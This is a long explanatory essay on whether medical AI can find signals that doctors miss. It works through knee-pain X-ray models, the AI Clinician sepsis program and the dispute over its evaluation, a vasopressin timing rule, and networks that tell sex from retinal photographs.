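Suppose every scan shows one of two patterns, A or B, and 100 people have each. Thirty people with pattern A fall ill, compared with 10 people with pattern B. The best possible model ranks everyone with pattern A above everyone with pattern B. Its AUROC is about 0.66, counting each tie as half a correct ranking. A larger network or a million more patients would not raise that figure, because the scans contain nothing else to learn, but adding a second input, such as a blood test, might.

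In Go, the position and the rules together determine who would win with perfect play, so a program can keep improving its judgement by searching further or learning more. A scan may contain only limited information about a patient's outcome, and nobody knows in advance how much. If a doctor or a model fails to find a sign, the scan may still contain one that a better model could find. If a model predicts outcomes successfully for new patients, the scans do contain some information about the outcome, though that information may concern something other than the disease.

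### Doctors' labels and patients' outcomes

Training labels limit a model in a different way. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a tumour and radiologists find 15 of them. A model that flagged only those 20 patients would be right about every patient, but if the radiologists' reports were used as the labels, it would appear to have raised five false alarms. Training on those labels would push the model towards missing the same five tumours.

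A model trained on doctors' labels can still be more reliable than a single doctor, because it learns from many doctors and their random errors partly cancel out. But it will tend to learn any mistake that most of them share. AlphaGo's imitation network had the same limitation, and self-play helped the program get past it by training on who won each game instead of on human moves. A medical model can similarly learn from what happened to patients instead of from doctors' labels.

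Emma Pierson, Jure Leskovec and colleagues did this with knee pain, as Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes. Doctors grade the severity of osteoarthritis, a disease in which joints break down, from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale of 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade does not capture. The scale's developers worked with white British populations in the 1950s.

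Pierson's team used X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 of them and held back the other 1,295 people's for testing. They trained it mainly to predict how much pain the patient reported in each knee, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower scores mean more pain. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features radiologists look for, which helped steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. During testing, its only input was the X-ray.

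The network's score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain among the test patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. The team also trained a network of the same design to predict the grade, and it accounted for 87% of the variation in grades. That second network was excellent by the usual standard of agreement with radiologists, but even a perfect copy of the grade would have accounted for only 10% of the variation in pain.

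Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30%, against 8%).

Leskovec went a little too far in telling Stanford HAI that these results show the pain "is, in fact, in the knee" and that AI would have failed to capture it otherwise. An X-ray can also contain clues to a patient's weight or age, which a network could use to predict pain that starts elsewhere. To check for this, the team adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, recruitment site, past knee injuries and several other factors. A one-point difference in the network's score went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain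 before the adjustment and a 0.77-point difference after it. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from something other than these factors, and damage in the knee is the obvious candidate.

The 43% figure is less secure. If X-rays contain hints of race, a network trained on both groups could learn that Black patients report more pain and lower their predicted scores. That would shrink the gap without finding any extra damage. The network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, but its score could still reflect both real damage and race. When the researchers trained a network without any Black patients, it reduced the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size reduced it by 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The researchers attribute the difference to diverse training data, which is plausible,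 but learned hints of race could explain part of it. The network trained without Black patients could not have learned directly that they report more pain, so its smaller reduction is safer evidence of damage that the grade misses.

It is harder to say whether the network found a sign that was new to radiologists. Its scores were not just a finer version of the radiologists' grade, because when the team sorted them into five groups of the same sizes as the grades, the two agreed for only 49% of knees. The grade and the 18 other features together accounted for 73% of the variation in the scores, and adjusting for all of them did not weaken the link between the scores and pain. But radiologists had recorded most of those features only for people whose osteoarthritis was visible on an X-ray at some point in the study. The team assumed that everyone else had none of these features, so some of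 the apparently new signal could be mild damage of a familiar kind that radiologists had not recorded.

The researchers could not identify what the X-ray network was using. *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis*, a review, describes a different network that separated painful from painless knees on MRI scans with an AUROC of 0.808. The regions it relied on often showed effusion synovitis, an inflammation of the joint lining with excess fluid. Doctors already know about that condition, and the X-ray network may have been picking up traces of it. Nobody has reported teaching radiologists to recognize what the X-ray network detects, so the finding cannot yet count as "new but learnable".

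The network also predicted pain at recruitment sites it had not been trained on. When the team trained it on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, it accounted for an average of 13% of the variation in pain, still more than the grade's 10%. But all five sites belonged to one research project, and the researchers say the result needs testing in independent populations. They also calculated that using the network's score in place of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, but they did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

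Outcome labels can also mislead in biomedical data, whereas the rules of Go determine who won each game. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites research in which a model used health costs to help allocate care, which may have put Black patients at a disadvantage. If a health system spends less on some patients than on others who are equally ill, a model trained on costs will rate the first group as healthier. Pain reports are closer to what doctors want to relieve, but two people may describe the same pain differently.

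### Why unnoticed signals are still likely

Despite all these differences from Go, people who expect medical discoveries from AI still have a good argument. Kohli writes that AI can "detect structure in overwhelming abundance", and biomedical data are abundant. A human genome has three billion base pairs. The knee X-rays that Pierson's team used contained about a million pixels each, while a Go board has 361 points. Neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, so the real difference is smaller than the difference in these counts, but a grade from 0 to 4 must still leave out much of what an X-ray shows. No radiologist has compared every small variation in thousands of knees with what the patients said about their pain.

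Doctors also get much poorer feedback than Go players. A professional Go player learns who won within hours and can study the game afterwards. Even with this feedback, professionals' habits led them to undervalue moves like Move 37. A radiologist may never find out how a patient fared, so doctors' habits are corrected less often and have probably left more useful signals unnoticed. The same lack of feedback makes medical discoveries hard to check.

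This makes it likely that useful signals exist, but a large number of variables also produces many false ones. If researchers test a million measurements unrelated to a disease, and accept any link that would arise by chance no more than one time in 20, they will find about 50,000 false links. Testing those again on new patients by the same standard would leave about 2,500, and stricter standards or further rounds would remove nearly all of them.

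Confounders and shortcuts are harder to remove because they are not chance patterns in one sample. Retesting on new patients from the same hospital will not remove them, and more data from that hospital will make the false signal look more certain.

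## Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

Confounders are an even bigger problem when a model recommends treatments, because doctors treat their sickest patients differently. The best-known such model is the AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis that researchers at Imperial College London and several American institutions described in 2018. It is probably medicine's closest counterpart to AlphaGo, because it learned to choose sequences of actions based on their final outcomes.

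In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that sepsis can progress to septic shock, in which fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure and more than 40% of patients die in hospital. Doctors have traditionally given intravenous fluids until they stopped helping, then added vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing the blood vessels. But too much fluid can do harm, and experts still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

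### How the AI Clinician learned

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the program from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. They trained it on 80% of these and used the rest to choose among versions. They ran the final test on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate, laboratory results and treatments already given.

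Hardly any two patients have the same 48 values, so the team used a clustering algorithm to sort similar steps into 750 groups, called states. The team also simplified the treatments by dividing fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, from none to large, which made 25 possible combinations.

The program then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. If 100 patients in one state received a certain treatment and 30 of them were in a second state four hours later, it gave that change a probability of 0.3. These probabilities took the place of the rules of Go. Survival was worth +100 and death −100, and each further step before the outcome brought these values 1% closer to zero.

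To find the best treatments, the program started with a random treatment for each state and calculated the expected reward. It then switched each state to the treatment with the highest expected reward, and repeated the calculation and the switching until the treatments stopped changing. The result was a policy, in effect a table listing one treatment for each of the 750 states.

On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In the test database, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time. The team estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions.

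That estimate is suspiciously high. In the test database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. If their records averaged about 14 steps, as they did in Boston, a survivor would be worth about 88 points. A 16.4% death rate would then give a value of about 59, close to the doctors' 56.9, while a value of 84.5 would mean that only about 2% of patients died. Komorowski and colleagues note that every attempt in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop a new treatment that reduces sepsis deaths had failed.

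### Estimating a policy's value from past patients

AlphaGo could try a strange move and play on, but nobody could let the AI Clinician experiment on patients. Its designers instead used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from the records of patients whose doctors were following a different one. Their method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the new policy's. The weight of patient i is

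wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

Here s is the patient's state at each of T steps and a is the treatment the patient received. π is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and b is the probability that doctors would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards, G:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

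If doctors give the policy's preferred treatment to one in four patients in a given clinical state, each of those patients counts four times, to stand in for the three who received something else. This weighting is fair if the four patients differ only by chance.

The weights become a problem when there are many steps. Suppose the policy always picks a single treatment and doctors make the same choice half the time at each of ten steps. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 17,000 patients, about 17 would match. Each of them gets a weight of 1,024 and everyone else gets zero, so the estimate depends entirely on those 17 people. If two of them died, the estimate would be about 76 (ignoring the 1% reductions), and if four died, it would be about 53. With 14 steps, only about one patient would match the policy throughout.

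The team softened its policy to choose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and a different treatment 1% of the time. This gives nearly every patient some weight, but in the example the 17 full matches would still account for about 90% of the total weight.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), by Omer Gottesman and colleagues, had already warned that most weights will be zero unless the policy is very similar to what doctors do. The method is therefore least reliable for unconventional policies, including any medical equivalent of Move 37.

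Luck could also have influenced which policy was chosen. The team built 500 versions and kept the one with the best cautious estimate on the Boston patients it had held back, a method that favours versions that happened to match a few survivors. The test on other hospitals helps guard against this, because those patients played no part in the choice. But when the team kept a policy fixed and modelled the doctors' behaviour in 500 different ways, the policy was clearly ahead in only 66.4% of the models.

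### The dispute over the estimate

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the original team had also evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and that it scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that something must be wrong with the model or the evaluation if leaving septic patients untreated looks better than treating them.

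The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They explained that the no-drug policy is evaluated using only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so in their view the same bias cannot be inflating its estimated performance.

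The explanation is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the method. The weights are supposed to correct for this kind of difference by counting the few untreated sick patients more heavily. If healthy patients still dominate the result, either there were too few untreated sick patients or the 750 states don't separate the sick from the healthy well enough. Either problem could also distort the AI Clinician's score, though we can't tell from the no-drug result by how much or in which direction.

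Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one patient, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their program advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one case proves nothing. They added that the patient's doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The case shows that the general method can produce alarming advice, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician would have given the same advice.

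The four-hour steps are a more serious concern. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure could collapse and recover within a single step. The record might then show a normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor, and a program could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour steps are "quite coarse" and called them an initial compromise. They defended rewarding only survival, arguing that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes made patients less likely to survive.

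They also denied that the program recommends treatments doctors hardly ever use. Doctors had chosen its preferred treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. A rate of 5% is enough to show that doctors are familiar with a treatment, but too low to evaluate a series of such choices. If doctors made the recommended choice 5% of the time, only about two patients in 17,000 would receive it three times in a row.

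The developers limited the program's originality for safety. They excluded any change of state that appeared fewer than five times in the training data, and an average state had only about 260 recorded steps. A treatment as rare as Move 37, at 1 in 10,000, would usually not have appeared in a state's records at all, so the program could not have recommended it. The program could only suggest something new by recommending known doses more often or for different patients.

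### Severity that the records do not show

Even with data on millions of patients, the program could attribute the effect of severe illness to a treatment. Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded state. Half of them have cold, mottled skin, which the database does not record. Whatever the doctor does, 40% of these patients will die, as will 10% of the others. Doctors give extra fluid to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others. Of the 100 who receive it, 34 die, compared with 16 of the 100 who do not. The program would estimate that extra fluid roughly doubles the risk of death, although in this example it has no effect. Importance weighting cannot correct this error, because it treats all 200 patients as alike.

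Palmer (2019) raised this problem in *Critical Care*, writing that it is hard to tell whether the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend less fluid reflects cause or association. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. A program could easily learn this from the records if doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively and many of them die anyway. The AI Clinician's team did remove one source of confusion by excluding patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors, since those doctors had probably given up hope.

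Unrecorded severity may also explain the team's other main result, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the program's advice. A doctor's dose can differ greatly from the recommended one only if at least one of the two is large. Large doses are given or recommended mostly for very sick patients, who are more likely to die.

The pattern also differed between databases. Jeter and colleagues point out that patients in Boston who received much less fluid than the program advised died nearly twice as often. In the other hospitals, however, a shortfall of as much as 1.2 litres made no visible difference. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test group of 3,417 patients was small, and that doctors do not know whether restricting fluids is harmful. If they are right, the larger database from the other hospitals gives little reason to prefer the program's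 fluid doses to smaller ones.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also answered a request for evidence that the model fitted the data. They simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. But this comparison tests the model only on the treatments doctors chose. A simulator for discovering better treatments would also have to predict what happens when doctors choose differently.

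### A later rule for vasopressin

Other teams have applied reinforcement learning to diabetes and mechanical ventilation. The most prominent recent work on sepsis is narrower in scope than the AI Clinician. It is about when doctors should add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first one.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to train a program to decide when to start vasopressin. The program worked in one-hour steps, and its reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure, which avoids two of the objections to the AI Clinician. They then tested the learned rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of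 these patients, while the rule would have started it in 87%. When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This result depended on the study's design. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. It also weakened, to an odds ratio of 0.91, when they gave less weight to distant rewards. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if it was linked to both agreement with the rule and survival by a ratio of about 1.46 each. The program's data did not include where the infection was or how soon doctors controlled its source, and either could have an effect that large.

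*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that vasopressin-type drugs reduced the risk of death by about 5% in pooled randomised trials, with a margin of error that included no benefit. The guide considers the learned rule's apparent benefit larger than expected, though it adds that better timing could still matter. In the CHEST Physician article *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

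In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported a randomised trial in which starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor other outcomes. This appears to be the trial that *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between two strategies. Doctors were to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other. In the records that Kalimouttou and colleagues studied, doctors had typically started vasopressin when that dose was 0.37, while the learned rule would have started it at 0.20.

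The trial did not test the learned rule, which uses more than the norepinephrine dose and might time vasopressin better than a fixed threshold. But the rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so it is not very selective, and it differs from ordinary practice mainly by treating more people, at lower norepinephrine doses. The trial makes it less likely that this would save lives, and more likely that unrecorded differences between patients produced the 19% figure.

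### What has reached patients

As of late 2026, neither the AI Clinician nor the vasopressin rule seems to have been tested in a randomised trial. The AI Clinician's developers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues assessed it against four dangers in sepsis treatment. The team behind the vasopressin rule plans to introduce it in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

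Several experiments have studied the doctors who would receive such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the AI Clinician's suggestions differed from what doctors had done. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) also based its work with clinicians on this program. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues continued this research in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Such experiments can show whether advice changes a prescription, but not whether the new prescription is better for the patient.

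Trials of fluids and vasopressors provide indirect evidence about the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues cited a small trial in which patient outcomes suggested a benefit from restricting fluids, and another in which earlier norepinephrine brought shock under control more often. The second is weak support by their own standards, since they had argued that short-term improvements can mislead. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that recent trials favour neither generous nor restrictive early fluids, and that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective. Morgenstern's *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) reviews the randomised trial of the same name, which compared restricted fluids and early vasopressors with larger volumes of fluid. Even if early vasopressors did clearly better in such a trial, the result would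 support only the AI Clinician's average advice, which specialists had suggested before the program existed. It would not show that the program can identify which patients need which treatment.

Nobody has yet shown that an unconventional recommendation from one of these programs helps patients. The vasopressin trial offers a practical way to find out. Hospitals could alternate between periods when doctors see a program's advice and periods when they do not, then compare how many patients survive.

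## Finding out what a biomedical model has seen

The sepsis programs are hard to judge because nobody knows how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. A model that only recognises something in an image or a blood sample is easier to check, because the right answer may already be on record. But a model can be right without anyone knowing why; Pierson's team, for example, could not say what its network was using in the knee X-rays. Researchers learned more about what the models were using in two other cases, one with photographs of the eye and the other with fragments of DNA in blood.

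### Telling men's eyes from women's

Eye doctors can photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, through the pupil. The photograph shows the optic disc, a bright, roundish spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye and arteries and veins branch out. The fovea, a small pit that gives the sharpest vision, lies to one side of the disc. Doctors have examined living retinas since the mid-1800s but never learned to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

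Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, showed in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) that a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. They trained it on photographs from 284,335 people, who were either volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, or patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. They then tested it on photographs from 12,026 other UK Biobank volunteers and 999 other EyePACS patients. Its AUROC for sex was 0.97 in both groups.

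The British volunteers were mostly white and healthy, while the American patients, whose clinics used several kinds of camera, were mostly Hispanic and diabetic. A quirk of one camera is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the network had trained on people from both sources, so the test was not external validation.

The result surprised eye doctors, and some doubted it. In a letter to a journal, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complained that nobody had replicated the result and that Google's team had neither shared its model nor explained it in detail. Their colleagues had suggested explanations ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara.

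Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs and made it public. It classified 82.9% of new photographs correctly. This figure can't be compared directly with the original AUROC of 0.97, because AUROC measures how often a model ranks a pair of photographs correctly, which is easier than classifying a single one. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 82.9% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91, which is closer to the original result than the accuracy alone suggests.

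*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) then tested the signal at a different institution. The team trained its network on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs, using a Google service that requires no programming. On later UK Biobank volunteers, the network had an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, its accuracy fell to 78.6%.

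Most of that fall came from diseased eyes. The network classified 85.4% of the 144 Moorfields patients with no disease at the fovea correctly, almost as good as before, but only 69.4% of the 108 with such disease. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on the fovea, but the diseased eyes may also have been too unlike the mostly healthy ones it had trained on. The signal still held in eyes without foveal disease at a new hospital, which makes it hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of one dataset.

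Replication alone does not rule out mascara, since women wear it in many countries. Dieck and colleagues ruled out one genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that a network could detect. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, though they could also have been wearing mascara.

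### Features that eye doctors could already measure

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), a group led from Kagoshima University in Japan, tried to solve the same problem without the network, using features that eye doctors already knew. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, the paper the letter was responding to, they measured these features in photographs of 112 healthy young adults. A weighted sum of a few measurements separated men from women with an AUROC of 0.78.

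Colour was one of the most useful features. The researchers calculated how much of the light from a patch of retina was red:

redness = R / (R + G + B)

R, G and B are the average red, green and blue intensities. Just to the temple side of the optic disc, men averaged 140 for red, 91 for green and 40 for blue, while women averaged 149, 106 and 52. Women's retinas were brighter in all three colors, but red made up a larger share of the total in men, about 51% compared with 49% in women. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that men have a thinner choroid, the layer behind the retina, so its large blood vessels show through more.

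The group later applied an extended version of the method to 1,653 healthy eyes from residents of Kumejima, a Japanese island, all aged 40 or over. They took 42 measurements from each photograph: 36 of colour at nine places, four of the angles of the main arteries and veins, one of the fovea's position relative to the optic disc, and one of the disc's shape. Women tended to have more oval discs than men, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc. To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to all the eyes but one, predicted the sex of the person left out, and repeated this for every eye.

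The result was an AUROC of 0.804. The group's later papers report this as an accuracy of 80.4% and compare it with 97% for Google's network, but both figures are AUROCs. Under the bell-curve conversion, they correspond to classifying about 73% and 91% of single photographs correctly.

Men's and women's photographs differ in the angles of the arteries, which mascara cannot change, so at least part of the difference is anatomical. Further evidence comes from *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023), which followed 109 Japanese schoolchildren from age 8.5 to 11.5. The accuracy of judging sex from the measurements rose from 56.3%, barely better than guessing, to 73.1%. The researchers think sex hormones may be responsible, though the sample is small.

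The difference does not seem to be a by-product of body size. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, used the formula's output as a score from 0, for a typically male retina, to 1, for a typically female one. Within each sex, the score had essentially no correlation with height, and its correlation with eyeball length was about −0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the score.

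In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to chess, Go and shogi, where programs reliably suggest the best moves but the reasons are often unclear. The comparison is a good one because professionals who study KataGo's moves also have to explain them with their own ideas, and a good reason they find for a move may not be why the program chose it. Similarly, the 42 measurements show how men's and women's retinas differ, but they don't show that Google's network uses those differences.

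### What a network can predict from sex and age

The same paper shows why a hidden sex signal matters to people looking for signs of disease. Smokers in Kumejima had an average retinal score of 0.39, compared with 0.57 for non-smokers, and lower scores are more masculine. But 69.5% of the men smoked, compared with 15.1% of the women, and smoking had no visible effect on the score within either sex. Among men, smokers averaged 0.34 and non-smokers 0.36. Among women, smokers averaged 0.65 and non-smokers 0.64.

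The paper's figures also show how well sex alone can predict smoking. Guessing that all the male residents smoked and none of the female residents did would give an AUROC of about 0.78. Google's network had an AUROC of 0.71 for smoking in UK Biobank. The gap between men's and women's smoking rates was probably much narrower there, so sex is unlikely to explain the whole result. But a network that appears to detect the effects of tobacco could owe some of its accuracy to recognising men.

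Age can mislead in the same way. Poplin and colleagues' network estimated a person's age with an average error of 3.3 years. They also trained a network to predict heart attacks and similar events over the next five years, and it reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for age alone. Only 150 people in the test group had such an event, so the uncertainty on each figure is larger than the difference between them. The photographs may contain additional signs of heart disease, but this result is weak evidence for them.

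### Teaching doctors the difference

Researchers at the University of British Columbia took ideas from a network and then tried to teach them to people. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

Researchers trained a network to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUROC on new photographs was 0.66 for one source and 0.73 for another. These scores are modest, but a copy trained with shuffled sex labels did no better than chance, so the network had learned something about sex.

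The researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's answer. The maps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea, but they could not show whether the network was responding to a vessel's width, colour or angle. The researchers therefore also altered photographs step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The more "male" versions acquired thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

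The team used these pictures to write 14 hypotheses, each about something software could measure, such as the number of vessel branches. It tested them on 100 photographs that the network had never processed and found support for nine. It then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and found support for five. Men's vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and covered more of the upper temple-side quarter of the retina. The ring around the optic disc was also darker in men.

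In the first 100 photographs, men and women differed in the number of branches by 1.07 standard deviations, which is a large difference. In the second test, on the next 400 photographs, the difference was 0.27. A small sample tends to exaggerate the differences that stand out in it. A team that had stopped after the first test would have reported four false leads and overstated the rest.

The researchers then recruited 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Everyone looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each. Finally, they repeated the 100-pair test without feedback.

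| Group | People | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye doctors | 26 | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 31 | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started out doing no better than guessing and improved by about 14 percentage points, far more than chance would produce. This is stronger evidence of learning than the grandmaster experiment, because 57 people each made 100 judgements per test and the right answers did not depend on a program's evaluation.

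It is less certain that they learned the five features. Even if the features were independent, an ideal observer using the differences found in the 400 photographs would identify the man's eye in only about 65% of pairs. The features are far from independent, since a retina with more vessel branches will also have more branching points, so people judging by eye should have scored well below 65%. They scored slightly above it. Perhaps the test pairs were easier than the 400 photographs, or people picked up other cues from the 50 practice pairs. A control group that practised without the presentation would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

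Delavari and colleagues note that people ended up about as good as the network, which they consider consistent with people having learned all the signals the network used. But two observers can reach the same score using different signals, and this network was much weaker than Google's.

An earlier attempt at teaching had done worse. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online with a tutorial on the angles between vessels, 50 practice photographs and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%. The best scored around 70%, but three or four of 210 people would score that high on 50 questions by chance. Their task was also harder, because they saw one photograph at a time. By the bell-curve conversion, 66% on pairs is equivalent to about 61% on single photographs, so the Canadian training still did better.

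In both experiments, eye doctors were no better than other people at telling a person's sex from the retina, despite their years of examining retinas for disease. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of people who sort day-old chicks into males and females, a job thought to need long experience. The hard part was finding a simple distinguishing feature. Once researchers had done that, beginners who learned the feature soon matched the professionals.

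The finding has no direct medical use, since a patient's sex is already in the medical record. The Canadian team has begun applying its approach to disease. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks to recognise sex in eyes damaged by diabetes, after matching men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. The saliency maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers wonder whether diabetes tends to damage different parts of the eye in each sex. So far this is only a hypothesis. The earlier study put 14 hypotheses of this kind through two rounds of testing, and nine failed.

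### The gap between 80% and 97%

The gap between the 42 measurements and Google's network is not necessarily the part of the signal that people cannot grasp, though Korot and colleagues write that matching a network's use of billions of tiny variations is "impossible for humans". Dieck and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the missing features may be "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

However, one figure comes from healthy Japanese islanders over 40, and the other from British volunteers and American patients. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to run both methods on the same photographs.

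The list of 42 measurements is also incomplete. It omits the number of vessel branches, which the Canadian team found to differ between the sexes. Including branches and other features might well raise the score, and so might a formula that let features interact instead of just adding them up.

The amount of data also matters. Among the networks Delavari and colleagues list, those trained on about 1,700 to 3,300 photographs had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.75, worse than the formula's with 1,653 eyes. Korot's network needed about 174,000 photographs to reach 0.93, and Google's needed about 1.8 million to reach 0.97. With a few thousand examples, then, a formula based on human knowledge of the eye did better than networks that found their own features. The networks did better only with far more examples than anyone has yet used to look for measurable differences.

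Some of the gap may come from cues outside the retina. The measurements show that part of the signal is anatomical, but a network that can use the whole photograph could also use eyelashes, make-up or the position of a person's face against the camera.

People can also understand a feature without being able to judge it by eye. In the 2020 study, the angle of one main artery differed between men and women by about 6 degrees on average, while individuals of the same sex typically varied by 11 or 12. Ipek Oruc, who led the Canadian research, overlooks this when she says in Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* that the gap between 66% and 100% shows there are more differences to discover. There probably are, given what the large networks can do, but some of the gap must come from people imperfectly using the differences they were taught.

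Retinal sex is therefore one of the clearest medical examples of a signal that experts did not expect. Part of the signal was new to people but learnable, since they went from guessing to modest success after 15 minutes of training. *Evolution of Oculomics*, a review of what doctors can learn about the body from the eye, still describes age and sex as features that human experts cannot discern in retinal scans. That was true of the doctors in the Canadian study only before their training. Nobody has tried to teach the rest of the signal with better features, more practice or measuring software, so it is still unknown whether people can learn it.

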